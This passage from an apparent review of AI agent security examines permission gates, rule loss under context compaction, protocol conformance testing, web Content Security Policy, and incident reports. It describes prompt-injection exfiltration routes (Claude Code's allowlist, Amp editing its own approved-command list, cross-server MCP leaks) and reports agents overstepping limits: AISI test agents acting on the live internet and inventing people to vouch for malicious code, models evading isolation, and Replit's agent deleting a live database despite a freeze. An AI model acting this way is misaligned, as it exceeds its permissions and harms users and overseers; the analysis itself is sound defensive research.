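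Compaction, in which a harness replaces older conversation with a summary, caused a different failure. The tested releases had renamed the fields that describe which messages a summary replaces, but Airlock still read the old names. When an untrusted document was among the recent messages that compaction keeps word for word, Airlock stopped tracking it and allowed the edit, even though the document was still in the text sent to the model.

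Updating Airlock to recognize the new names fixed the problem with compaction, but the next restart erased the labels again. Rebuilding the labels from the conversation history before each decision worked after both compaction and restarts, but that version failed 41 of the project's 390 tests because the test environment lacked a function it needed. A third version kept no labels and blocked any action based on a summary whose sources it couldn't identify. It stopped all eight forbidden edits, but also all four legitimate ones.

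Xia and colleagues derive from such cases five questions for a designer to answer about any check: whether every action reaches it, whether it handles every kind of request, whether its saved state lasts long enough, whether the components that write and read that state agree on its format, and who can change any of this.

### Actions beside the gate

Other tests found gaps in released software without changing any settings. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks, five of which can pause for a person's approval before a tool runs. In all five, if the agent proposed two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other could run during the pause, so rejecting the request could come too late to stop that action.

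The gate did block the action that came after it. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph, one of the five frameworks. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 363 that came after it did. Whether this is a failure depends on what the host expects a pause to cover. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole run, so a host could reasonably expect everything to stop. In tests built to provoke the problem, live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem could rarely occur.

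In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) compared what controls recorded with what the operating system recorded. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act, including tool calls, direct network connections and background processes. By their analysis, five of these paths avoid every control above the kernel, however many a host combines.

The test workload had 15 actions, which used four of the paths. A permission check inside the harness, combined with a gateway in front of its tools, covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, covered seven of those eight and no tool calls. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the tests didn't include that combination.

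### Turning a protocol specification into tests

Agents often use shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to each other. An implementation conforms to a protocol if it does what the written specification requires.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, describe a way to test this that starts from the specification's text:

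1. They extract each clause that affects behaviour or security, and record whom it binds and how strongly. Specifications use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. MCP yielded 37 clauses.
2. They turn the clauses into structured records of who can act, under what conditions, and what changes as a result. Each record is marked as normal protocol behaviour, an outside event such as an expiring credential, or an attacker's action.
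3. A program compiles the records into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A model checker then searches the reachable states, within a size limit, for one that breaks a security property.
4. If it finds one, the researchers replay the steps that led there against real software.

One such property requires that closing a session s also ends the credentials issued for it:

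session(s) = closed implies credentials(s) = revoked.

For MCP, the checker finds a short counterexample. A session opens and closes, and its credentials remain valid. No attacker is involved.

A counterexample shows that the specification permits a bad state, but somebody had to decide that the state was bad. Zheng and Zhang chose 11 security principles themselves, and some of them ask for more than the protocols do. They therefore label each property by its source:

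| Label | Source of the property | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated by the specification | A MUST clause | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs | The implementation breaks the standard |
| Recommended by the specification | A SHOULD clause or similar advice | MCP servers should expire credentials | The implementation ignores advice |
| Hardening | The researchers' security principles | A2A agents should not delegate more authority than they have | The protocol's design has a gap |
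| Completeness | The researchers' model of a full protocol | A protocol should define how sessions begin and end | Part of the protocol is missing |

The labels show who can fix a problem. If software breaks a MUST clause, its developer has a bug to repair. If the specification doesn't cover the behavior, the developer has broken no rule, and the complaint should go to whoever writes the protocol. The labels also address an objection to formal models of this kind, that researchers can find as many violations as they like by writing stricter properties.

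### Passing every required check

A2A shows how little conformance may guarantee. It has no equivalent of AgentKernel's subset rule, so an agent that receives permission only to read a calendar could pass on permission to edit it, and the software could still satisfy the whole specification. An auditor who tested only the properties the specification requires would report full conformance.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended version of the method to five protocols. Of 55 combinations of protocol and security check, 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 didn't apply or weren't tested. Tests on real software confirmed 12 failures. Only failures backed by a MUST clause count as non-conformance, and many of the 35 concern recommendations or hardening instead.

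In one clear case of non-conformance, MCP's official software library let five injected instructions through unchanged, despite the specification's rule about sanitising tool outputs. Fixing the library would make it conform to the specification, but tool outputs still wouldn't be safe to obey, because nobody has a reliable filter for injected instructions.

Ordinary conformance tests can miss violations of even mandatory requirements, because they usually send messages to a running server and examine the replies. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the specification with the source code of MCP's official libraries, and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. Two tools that tested from the outside exposed none of these gaps.

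More problems appear when protocols are combined. Suppose an agent has one MCP server that fetches web pages and another that reads local files. A web page contains an instruction to read a private file and send its contents to an outside address. The agent reads the file with the second server and sends it with the first. Each server does what its specification allows, and neither specification has a rule against a web page causing a file to leave the computer.

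Zheng and colleagues modelled eight such combinations and wrote 43 security properties for them, and the checker found counterexamples to 30. That proportion depends heavily on which properties researchers choose. *AgentRFC*, which used five combinations and a different set of properties, reported 20 failures out of 21. The models are also small, with only a few agents and sessions, so a property that holds in one of them might fail in a larger system.

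The count of responsibility gaps is more useful to a host. In 18 of the 32 gaps, a specification assigned a duty but the library had no mechanism for carrying it out. No protocol assigned responsibility for the software that joins it to another protocol. The host has to supply that safeguard itself, and conformance tests won't reveal that it is missing.

### Facts lost between one control and the next

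The same problem can arise between security controls inside a single system. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) give the example of a gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter must then translate that name into a bank account number. A compromised adapter substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The final check finds a valid signature and a permitted type of payment, so it lets the money go without checking that the account belongs to the merchant the gateway approved.

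CONTINUITY requires evidence for every change. Here, a trusted directory must have signed a statement that merchant 9 uses that account. The final check also confirms that the approval is current and unused.

Zheng and Yang, who founded the company ZAST.AI, tested the system against 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each combination. None of the 2,560 attacks caused harm. The system completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review. The best of six incomplete setups combined a gateway with a final permit and allowed harm in 65.6% of attacks.

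The incomplete setup handled 44 of the 128 cases (32 faults in each of four settings), leaving 84, or 65.6%. That percentage measures how much of the researchers' own list a design covers, and gives little indication of how often attacks would succeed in practice. The tests inserted the bad requests directly, so no language model took part.

According to the paper, even with a complete chain of evidence, CONTINUITY will "faithfully preserve and enforce an incorrect conclusion" if the trusted directory has the wrong account for merchant 9.

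### Rules lost when the harness shortens the conversation

Many hosts put some of their rules in the text that the model reads, where they share limited space with everything else. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must not delete release files until a particular verification succeeds. As logs and comments accumulate, the harness shortens the history and may drop the rule or summarize it as "clean up files when appropriate". The rule may also survive but apply to the wrong object, for instance when "this repository" comes to mean a different one.

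Santos-Grueiro took recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and replayed them with less and less room. Pressure, written ρ, compares the ordinary material with the space left for it:

ρ = tokens of ordinary material / tokens of space available for it.

Above 1, the material no longer fits. The table shows how often the rule survived intact.

| Framework and method of shortening | Location of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
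|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keep beginning and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, drop older events | Protected system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drop older events | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarise | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

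The results depended mostly on where the rule was located. Pressure in the original recordings was far lower than in the experiment, peaking at 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands, so the experiment shows what the software does when space runs out, but not how often that happens.

Protected space can also fill up if a host has many rules. In 48 overload tests, a harness that included as many of the active rules as would fit called the model with an incomplete set 25 times. Checking beforehand that the whole set fit reduced this to zero, but the agent stopped in those 25 cases.

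No model proposed a forbidden action in Santos-Grueiro's behavioural test, which covered 90 runs across five models. However, only 20 of those runs had a missing or damaged rule, and by the formula in the previous section, no failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in every run, so the models could have worked out what to avoid.

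Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents that reliably followed a rule while it was visible began to break it after compaction shortened the history and removed the rule. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms. A likely reason is that models learn general norms in training, but know a company's refund limit only if someone tells them. Chen also wrote text that caused the summary to omit a rule, which raised one model's violation rate from 0% to 65%. Keeping the rules in a fixed place, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero, though Chen reports cases where this still fails.

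Santos-Grueiro recommends that the host also keep a copy of its policy outside the conversation and have a gate check each proposed action against that copy. This check works even if the model never receives the rule.

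## Measurements of the policies people write

Researchers wrote most of the policies in the experiments so far, often knowing which attacks the benchmark contained. Measuring how good policies are in ordinary use requires collecting the ones that hosts deploy. The largest such collection comes from the web, where browsers have enforced since the early 2010s rules that individual websites write.

### Content Security Policy

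In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a page on someone else's website, for example by posting a comment that the site fails to clean. Visitors' browsers then run the script as if the site had written it, so it can read their data or act in their name. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence. The site sends rules with each page, and the browser refuses to load or run anything the rules exclude. A typical rule lists the domains that may supply scripts.

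The browser enforces a policy that each site's author writes. Almost every author wants the site's own scripts to run and an attacker's scripts to be blocked, so researchers can grade a policy without asking its author what it was for, which is rarely possible with agents.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, collected policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hostnames. Only 0.16% of the hostnames had a policy, and many of the policies were duplicates. One group of Alibaba shops used the same policy on more than 600,000 hostnames. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies.

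A program judged a policy bypassable if it had at least one of four faults:

1. It allows inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, without requiring a secret marker. Injected scripts are often inline.
2. It restricts scripts but not plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts themselves.
3. It allows scripts from any host, through a wildcard or a general entry such as "https:".
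4. It allows a domain where the researchers had found a file that an attacker could use to run code.

| Policies | Number | Inline scripts | Plug-ins | Any host | Unsafe domain | Bypassable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 12.04% | 22.12% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced, meant to stop injected scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 9.40% | 21.48% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strictest | 2,437 | 0% | 14.28% | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

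The strictest group contains only policies with neither the first nor the third fault, and about half of them still failed. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% gained no protection against script injection.

The 99% figure is how often the policy would have failed to help once an attacker had found a flaw that let them inject something. It is not the share of sites that attackers could break into. The plug-in check is also outdated, because browsers no longer run Flash. However, the program looked for only a few kinds of unsafe file, so Weichselbaum and colleagues consider their count of unsafe lists a lower bound.

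### Why lists of trusted domains failed

The most common fault, allowing inline scripts, probably arose because many sites already had scripts written into their pages. A policy that blocked those scripts would have broken the site until someone rewrote the code. Allowing them kept everything working but removed the protection. This is the pattern described earlier, in which a host widens P to fix the blocked actions that people notice.

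Unsafe domains are a subtler problem. When an author lists a domain, the browser accepts any script from it, including ones the author has never seen. Many domains offer data through an older technique called JSONP, in which the requesting page supplies a function name and the server returns a script that starts with that name. If an attacker supplies code instead of a name, the trusted domain returns that code as a script, and the browser runs it because the domain is on the list.

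Weichselbaum and colleagues found 194,908 domains with JSONP and 101,330 that hosted AngularJS, a library that evaluates expressions it finds in a page. An attacker who can load AngularJS from a domain the policy lists can inject an expression for it to run, even if the site never uses the library. Of the 15 domains listed most often in policies, 14 had a file that could help an attacker, although for two of these the attacker would also need a further weakness in the policy.

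These files were harmless to the domains that served them, so their owners had no reason to remove them. The site's author would have had to inspect everything on every listed domain and keep doing so. The median policy listed 12 domains, and 94.8% of policies of that length were bypassable. As a rough illustration, suppose unsafe domains were the only fault and each domain was safe independently with probability q. Then

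q¹² = 0.052, so q ≈ 0.78.

Even if 78% of domains were safe, a list of 12 would fail this often, and a list of three would fail about half the time.

Removing unsafe files from the most popular domains would have changed little. The ten domains most useful to attackers were enough to bypass 68% of policies, but without those domains' unsafe files, attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other domains. Listing an exact file instead of a whole domain didn't reliably prevent bypasses either. For privacy reasons, browsers ignore the file path after a redirect, so a redirecting page on any listed domain could lead to a different file.

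The proposed remedy was to replace lists of allowed domains with nonces, which are random values that a site uses once. The site puts the same nonce in the policy and on each script it wants to run, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker can't guess the nonce, so an injected script doesn't run. Policy authors only have to mark their own scripts instead of predicting what is on other people's servers.

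Large sites also load scripts from within other scripts, and marking all of those would be a lot of work. The `strict-dynamic` keyword lets a marked script load others without separate markers, but this extends trust to whatever the marked script loads. If it loads a file from a web address taken from text that an attacker controls, the attacker's file can still run. At the time of the study, fewer than 1% of policies with a script rule used nonces.

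### Policies that go bad without an edit

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of these, 1,233 enforced a policy on at least one day. CSP has a report-only mode, in which the browser reports what a policy would block without blocking it. Of 449 sites that tried out content rules this way, 251 (56%) never enforced any. Some sites spent months updating their lists before giving up.

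More than 13% of the sites that tried to control scripts listed a domain that had expired, contained an obvious typo, or pointed to a private network address. Anyone can register an expired domain and serve scripts from it, and the browser will accept them. A sound policy can therefore start letting attackers in without being edited.

Of the 1,233 sites, 58% used CSP for something other than restricting content, such as forcing encrypted connections or controlling which sites could embed their pages. These rules are much simpler to write than content restrictions. Roth and colleagues contacted operators who still used an older embedding control, and more than 100 replied. The replies suggested that CSP's reputation for complexity had discouraged people from using even its easy parts. On average, the archive had copies of a site for only 1,031 of the 2,557 days, so the dates of individual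 changes are approximate.

### Who writes an agent's policy

Nobody has a comparable collection of agent policies, which are often private and come in many formats. The closest thing to an overview is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, which covers 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Its evidence on the production systems comes from public documentation.

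| Mechanism | What the person does | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which folders, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 of 21 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 of 21 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra; software compares actions with the request or past behaviour | 5 | 0 of 21 |

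No production system therefore let users set the labels that the information-flow theorems depend on. This finding may be out of date, since Kravchenko and colleagues built their FIDES comparison from parts of Microsoft's agent framework.

The survey also breaks policy specification into 14 "policy layers" from 11 products. Claude Code accounts for three: a rules file, a list of blocked commands, and hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points. End users write four of the layers, and developers and administrators write nearly all the rest. Eleven are static, meaning someone sets them before the agent is deployed, and the other three last for one session. None of the 14 adapts to the job during a task. Some researchers have proposed policies that a model drafts for each request, but the survey found none in production.

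Five of the 14 layers rely on the model obeying instructions in its own prompt. Nothing in those layers stops a model that disobeys, so they don't guarantee that E ⊆ P, however good the policy is. The count of five is slightly uncertain because only two of the survey's four examples of such layers appear among the 14 in its table.

### Approval fatigue and loose rules

The survey argues that agent security is fundamentally a problem of interaction between agents and people, because only the user knows what the user intended. An automatic defence that infers intent from a request is limited by how vague the request is. For example, "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change a database, and even a better model can't recover a preference the user never stated. A model that judges another model's actions is also open to injection. By contrast, a user who permits reading only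 within one project folder has written a rule that software can check exactly.

The survey gives two replies to the objection that models keep improving. It is right that better models still can't know unstated preferences. Its claim that judging models will stay just as open to attack is less convincing, because newer models already resist many injections that worked on older ones, although adaptive attacks still get through. The survey also treats the similar choices of 21 vendors as evidence that human control works best. But vendors may choose approval prompts because they are cheap to build, and the survey says the current versions work badly.

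The main problem is approval fatigue. Asking Claude Code to reorganise a login module can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them. The gate still runs before every action, but a person who approves everything has in effect set P to whatever the agent proposes.

The usual ways of reducing prompts loosen the rules or move the decision elsewhere. An "always allow" button adds a permission that outlasts the task it was for, as with the saved approval in OpenCode described earlier. The survey found only two systems with real support for narrowing permissions again, though users of some others can edit the settings by hand. A sandbox lets the harness skip prompts for actions that stay inside it. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but safety then depends on the sandbox's configuration.

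Asking only about risky actions looks more promising. The research system RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its own tests with a 2% loss of utility, but no production system in the survey had adopted it. Another system, AutoPermissions, predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, so it was wrong about one time in seven. Even a correct prediction of what a tired user would click may not match what that user wants. The survey included no user study, so it doesn't show how often fatigue leads people to approve something harmful.

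### Whether there is a policy engine at all

Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 public agent projects, mostly by reading their source code with help from AI agents. People rechecked a sample of 15. Every project that ran tools in containers, which give a program its own restricted view of files and the network, also had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the other projects.

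Containers appeared in 31% of projects, so the overall share with a policy engine should be about

0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with these percentages. The paper reports that the share of projects with both features is 0.89, which is impossible if only 31% have containers. It also reports that the two occur together 3.4 times as often as they would by chance, but the percentages imply 1/0.47, or about 2.1 times. The link between containers and policy engines may well be real, but it is weaker than reported.

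Hu also found that 40% of projects kept no record of security events and only 5% kept a record designed to reveal tampering, so in many projects an inspector couldn't confirm from a log that the gate had run. A project also counts as having a policy engine even if its only rule allows everything.

### Rules in public repositories

Coding agents keep much of their configuration in the project's repository, where researchers can read it. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) found 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub through topic tags, mentions of configuration files, curated lists and plug-in marketplaces. They removed duplicates and repositories with little agent configuration, including those with only an instruction file, which left 3,171. Of these, 511 were collections of skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks), and 2,660 were working setups with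 several kinds of component.

Their scanner looked for three kinds of security exposure. The last column leaves out setups that lack the relevant kind of component.

| Exposure | All setups | Setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool server with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% of 1,063 |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% of 533 |
| Skill that pre-approves broad use of tools | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% of 1,988 |
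| Any of the three | 409 (15.4%) | |

The first exposure resembles the expired web domains because the code can change while the rule stays the same. The configuration names a package, and the harness may fetch whatever version its publisher currently offers. A permission to run Python with any arguments is an example of the second exposure, since it lets the agent run any Python program.

The scanner initially counted unrestricted permission to run `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission doesn't cover using `find` to start other programs. The same team had written a second program to check the scanner, and it contained the same mistake, so the two agreed on 62 wrong findings. Whoever audits a policy has to know how the particular harness interprets each rule.

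One of the researchers also reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the recorded labels, but with only 70.7% of the labels in disputed cases that a language model had decided. The disputed cases hardly affect the totals. With three formatting problems included, 17.8% of setups would have a finding if every disputed case were rejected, and 18.3% if every one were accepted.

The 15.4% figure measures what people wrote down. A maintainer may want an agent to run any Python program, perhaps inside a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, in which case the permission is in both P and I. Kapner and colleagues can show that P is large, but to find the part outside I, they would need to know what the job requires, for instance by rerunning it with fewer permissions. They also didn't check how many exposures the scanner missed. Their search favoured projects that advertise their agent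 tooling, and private company setups may be quite different.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, took a wider sample of 10,008 public repositories, using searches across four levels of popularity. Only 846 contained agent configuration files, 6,145 in total. The sample also had 24,436 workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests and releases automatically. A third of the workflow files declared what permissions they needed, compared with 31 (0.5%) of the agent files.

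That gap is partly due to format. GitHub Actions has a standard field for permissions, while agent configurations have no common syntax. The program that searched for declarations found 37 in the agent files, but six were false matches. An agent whose file has no declaration doesn't necessarily have unlimited access, since the harness may ask a person for approval by default. A declaration also doesn't always restrict the agent. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's declared list, while Codex, Windsurf and some others do little or nothing to enforce the list.

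Madatha, who also proposes a tool for managing these files, considers copying the most robust finding. In the study, 10.1% of configuration files were exact duplicates across independent repositories. But that percentage is based on about 30,581 files, the combined number of agent and workflow files. Four fifths of them are workflows, so the figure doesn't show how often people copy agent policies.

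The study also found that 58% of agent files had never changed. Many were new, and the median agent file was four months old, compared with 17 months for workflows. The difference is smaller after adjusting for age, with a median of 0.4 changes a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. An unchanged policy may also be a good one.

### A rules file compared with a gate

Many configuration files contain plain instructions for the model to read. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested the effect of such a file and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment. Coding agents worked on small projects with permission prompts off and were given either no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral text of about the same length.

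Three of the agents faced four temptations. In the first, a service refused a request, but a forbidden route would have worked. In the second, an access token left in the project made a destructive command possible. In the third, a planted instruction told the agent to send its own token to another address. In the fourth, a file recommended a made-up software package. In each test, the rules file had an extra rule about the relevant boundary. Each condition had 15 runs per temptation. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate that blocked a fixed list of requests.

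Agents behind the gate attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. Those five runs all used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. With the neutral text and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, but the service refused them in three of those.

These results don't show whether the rules file restrained the agents. Because of a script error, the gate was always in front of those three temptations, both in runs with the rules file and in runs with no file, so there is no measure of what would have happened without the gate. The published plan also required 20 runs for a verdict, and there were only 15. The one hint of an effect came from OpenCode, which used the token it found in all five runs without the file. With the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate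 blocked one attempt to use it.

Ordinary programming tasks gave a clearer result. The file required agents to do exactly what the task specified. It also required any request a client might repeat, such as a payment, to carry a key so that repeating it has no further effect. Codex CLI added this requirement to parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI's reading was defensible because the file also required the strictest reading of any unclear requirement, but the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading.

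The same text therefore worked as different rules for different agents. A prose policy has no definite P until a model interprets it, so a host that switches models may change its policy without editing the file. The gate's list applied equally to every agent, which was possible because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance. The gate would have let through any forbidden request missing from the list.

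## Incident reports: was the check missing, or did it permit the action?

Counting broad settings doesn't show whether any of them has led to harm. Incident reports come closer, because they describe what an agent did and what, if anything, was meant to stop it. In some incidents, no check covered the harmful action. In others, an attacker or the agent got around a check, or a check ran and allowed the action. In that last case, the system may have conformed fully to its pattern.

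### Eleven attacks on released agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven prompt injection attacks on products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. It assesses each attack against five principles: least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance and the "human weak link". Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter the trusted parts of the system. The "human weak link" principle means that a design should account for people approving or configuring things wrongly.

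The paper's summary table and its descriptions of the attacks don't quite agree:

| Principle | Attacks marked in the summary table | Attacks whose description names it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The descriptions and the summary table differ on three attacks. In one, planted text got into ChatGPT's long-term memory and made the app send later conversations to an attacker. The description cites a failure of least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, but the table doesn't. For an attack on Cursor, the description also cites complete mediation and tamper resistance, which the table doesn't mark. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, the table marks the human weak link, but the description doesn't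 name it.

A missing check can also count as a violation of least privilege, because an agent with no gate in front of it has more privilege than it needs. These counts therefore can't be read as three or four failures of the gate and six or seven failures of the policy. For example, one attack used a tool that let the coding agent Devin open any port on its machine to the internet. The table marks this as a violation of least privilege and not of complete mediation, yet the description mentions no check on the tool. Information flow can't separate the cases either, since it applies to all eleven.

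The descriptions give enough detail to sort the attacks by what happened at the check instead:

| What happened at the check | Attacks |
|---|---|
| No check covered the harmful step | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT memory, ChatGPT Operator, both attacks on Devin, Terminal DiLLMa, AI ClickFix |
| The attack got around a check or altered it | DeepSeek, Amp |
| The rules or settings let the action through | Claude Code, Cursor |

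Some of these placements are debatable. Terminal DiLLMa sends harmful control codes to a user's terminal through a command-line tool, and the paper attributes this to "insufficient or incorrect" validation, so a weak check may have existed. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had turned off approval for a connected tool or chosen a mode with few prompts. That could count as a missing check, but the product did have one, which was skipped because of the developer's settings.

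An attacker got Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, to edit the settings file that held its own list of pre-approved commands. After that edit, the gate could apply the list correctly and still allow the attacker's command. The agent's actions stayed inside P because the attacker had written part of P, so a log of the gate's later decisions would have looked normal.

Adding the missing checks for the seven attacks in the first row would leave the host with the harder job of deciding what each check should allow. The paper suggests limiting Devin's tool to a safe range of ports, but says the safe range may depend on the task. For Copilot, it notes that nobody can list every safe web address. It also rejects asking Operator users to confirm every page, because they may lack the expertise or patience.

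### The Claude Code allowlist

The clearest case of a check that ran and permitted harm involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2025, it asked the developer for approval before running most shell commands, including many that could send data to unknown servers. It did not ask before reading files in the current project or running commands from a built-in list that it treated as safe.

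Each of these choices was reasonable on its own. A coding agent reads files constantly, and a prompt for each one would soon cause approval fatigue. But in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the security researcher who reported the flaw explains that several commands on the safe list could send data out, because they were tools for checking network connections and normally contact an outside server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions only one such command, but the researcher identified four. If an attacker planted instructions in a file, the agent could read a secret key from the project and send it out without prompting the developer at either step.

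The gate worked as designed. It compared the command with the list, found it there, and let it run. A conformance inspection would have found the approval step in the right place and working. The mistake was in P, which included both reading a secret and contacting any server. Whoever wrote the list probably thought about what the commands are for, but not about everything they can do. Singh and Srinivasa's guard, which ignored the contents of requests, had a similar gap.

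The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four commands from the list, so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Version 1.0.4 contains the fix, and Anthropic has since forced users of versions older than 1.0.24 to update. The entry doesn't say which commands were removed from the list. If Anthropic followed the proposal, the fix made P smaller and left the gate unchanged, and developers who test their connections now see a few extra prompts.

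Official records can easily make a policy fault look like something else. The advisory says that an attacker could "bypass" the confirmation prompts, although the allowlist itself waived them. The title of MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) correctly identifies the allowlist as the problem. But the record categorizes the flaw as command injection, which normally means that a program failed to clean special characters out of a command. Anyone who counted policy faults by category would miss this one. The record also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", so this was a researcher's finding with no known victims.

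A related fault turned up a year later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code had pre-approved a whole website for its web-fetching tool, including areas where attackers could put their own files. Requests for those files ran without a permission prompt and could signal information to an attacker. People who wrote website policies made the same mistake when they trusted entire domains.

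The built-in approval also overrode a developer's own restrictions on tools. Under Anthropic's default rules, the check ran and allowed the request, but for a developer with a narrower list, the software had bypassed the check. An auditor has to decide whose policy to apply before classifying such a case.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations.

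In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

No agent left its sandbox or tried to, and the sandbox kept agents away from AISI's other systems as intended. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In the earlier notation, P included the entire internet, while the set I included little more than the downloads the task required. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training would need such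 instructions.

By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure of the mechanism, in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls these an authority failure and a containment failure. The distinction is useful, but neither incident fits it perfectly. Willison (2026), in a blog post on AISI's report, was most surprised that the agents ran without any network sandboxing, which is a missing check. It is also fair to say that the configuration permitted the actions, because somebody chose to allow internet access. But once access was on, AISI had no control that could have let an agent download a tool and stopped it from messaging a stranger. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, as it had already done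 for all its other evaluations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise treats the OpenAI incident as partly a failure of least privilege, because the agents exploited access they had received for a narrower purpose.

AISI says the setting came about because it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The rule hadn't changed, but newer agents began to use parts of P that older ones had not.

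The policy was one cause, and a mistake in the task prompt was another. In a number of runs, the mistake led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

### A deleted database and an over-broad role

An agent can also do damage without an attacker or a difficult security challenge. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had direct access to it during development because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

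SaaStr had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text for the model to read, and SaaStr says users had no way to enforce one on Replit's platform. The account therefore supports the claim that the agent's permission was too broad, but no check approved the deletion, because there was none between the agent and the live data that could have blocked it.

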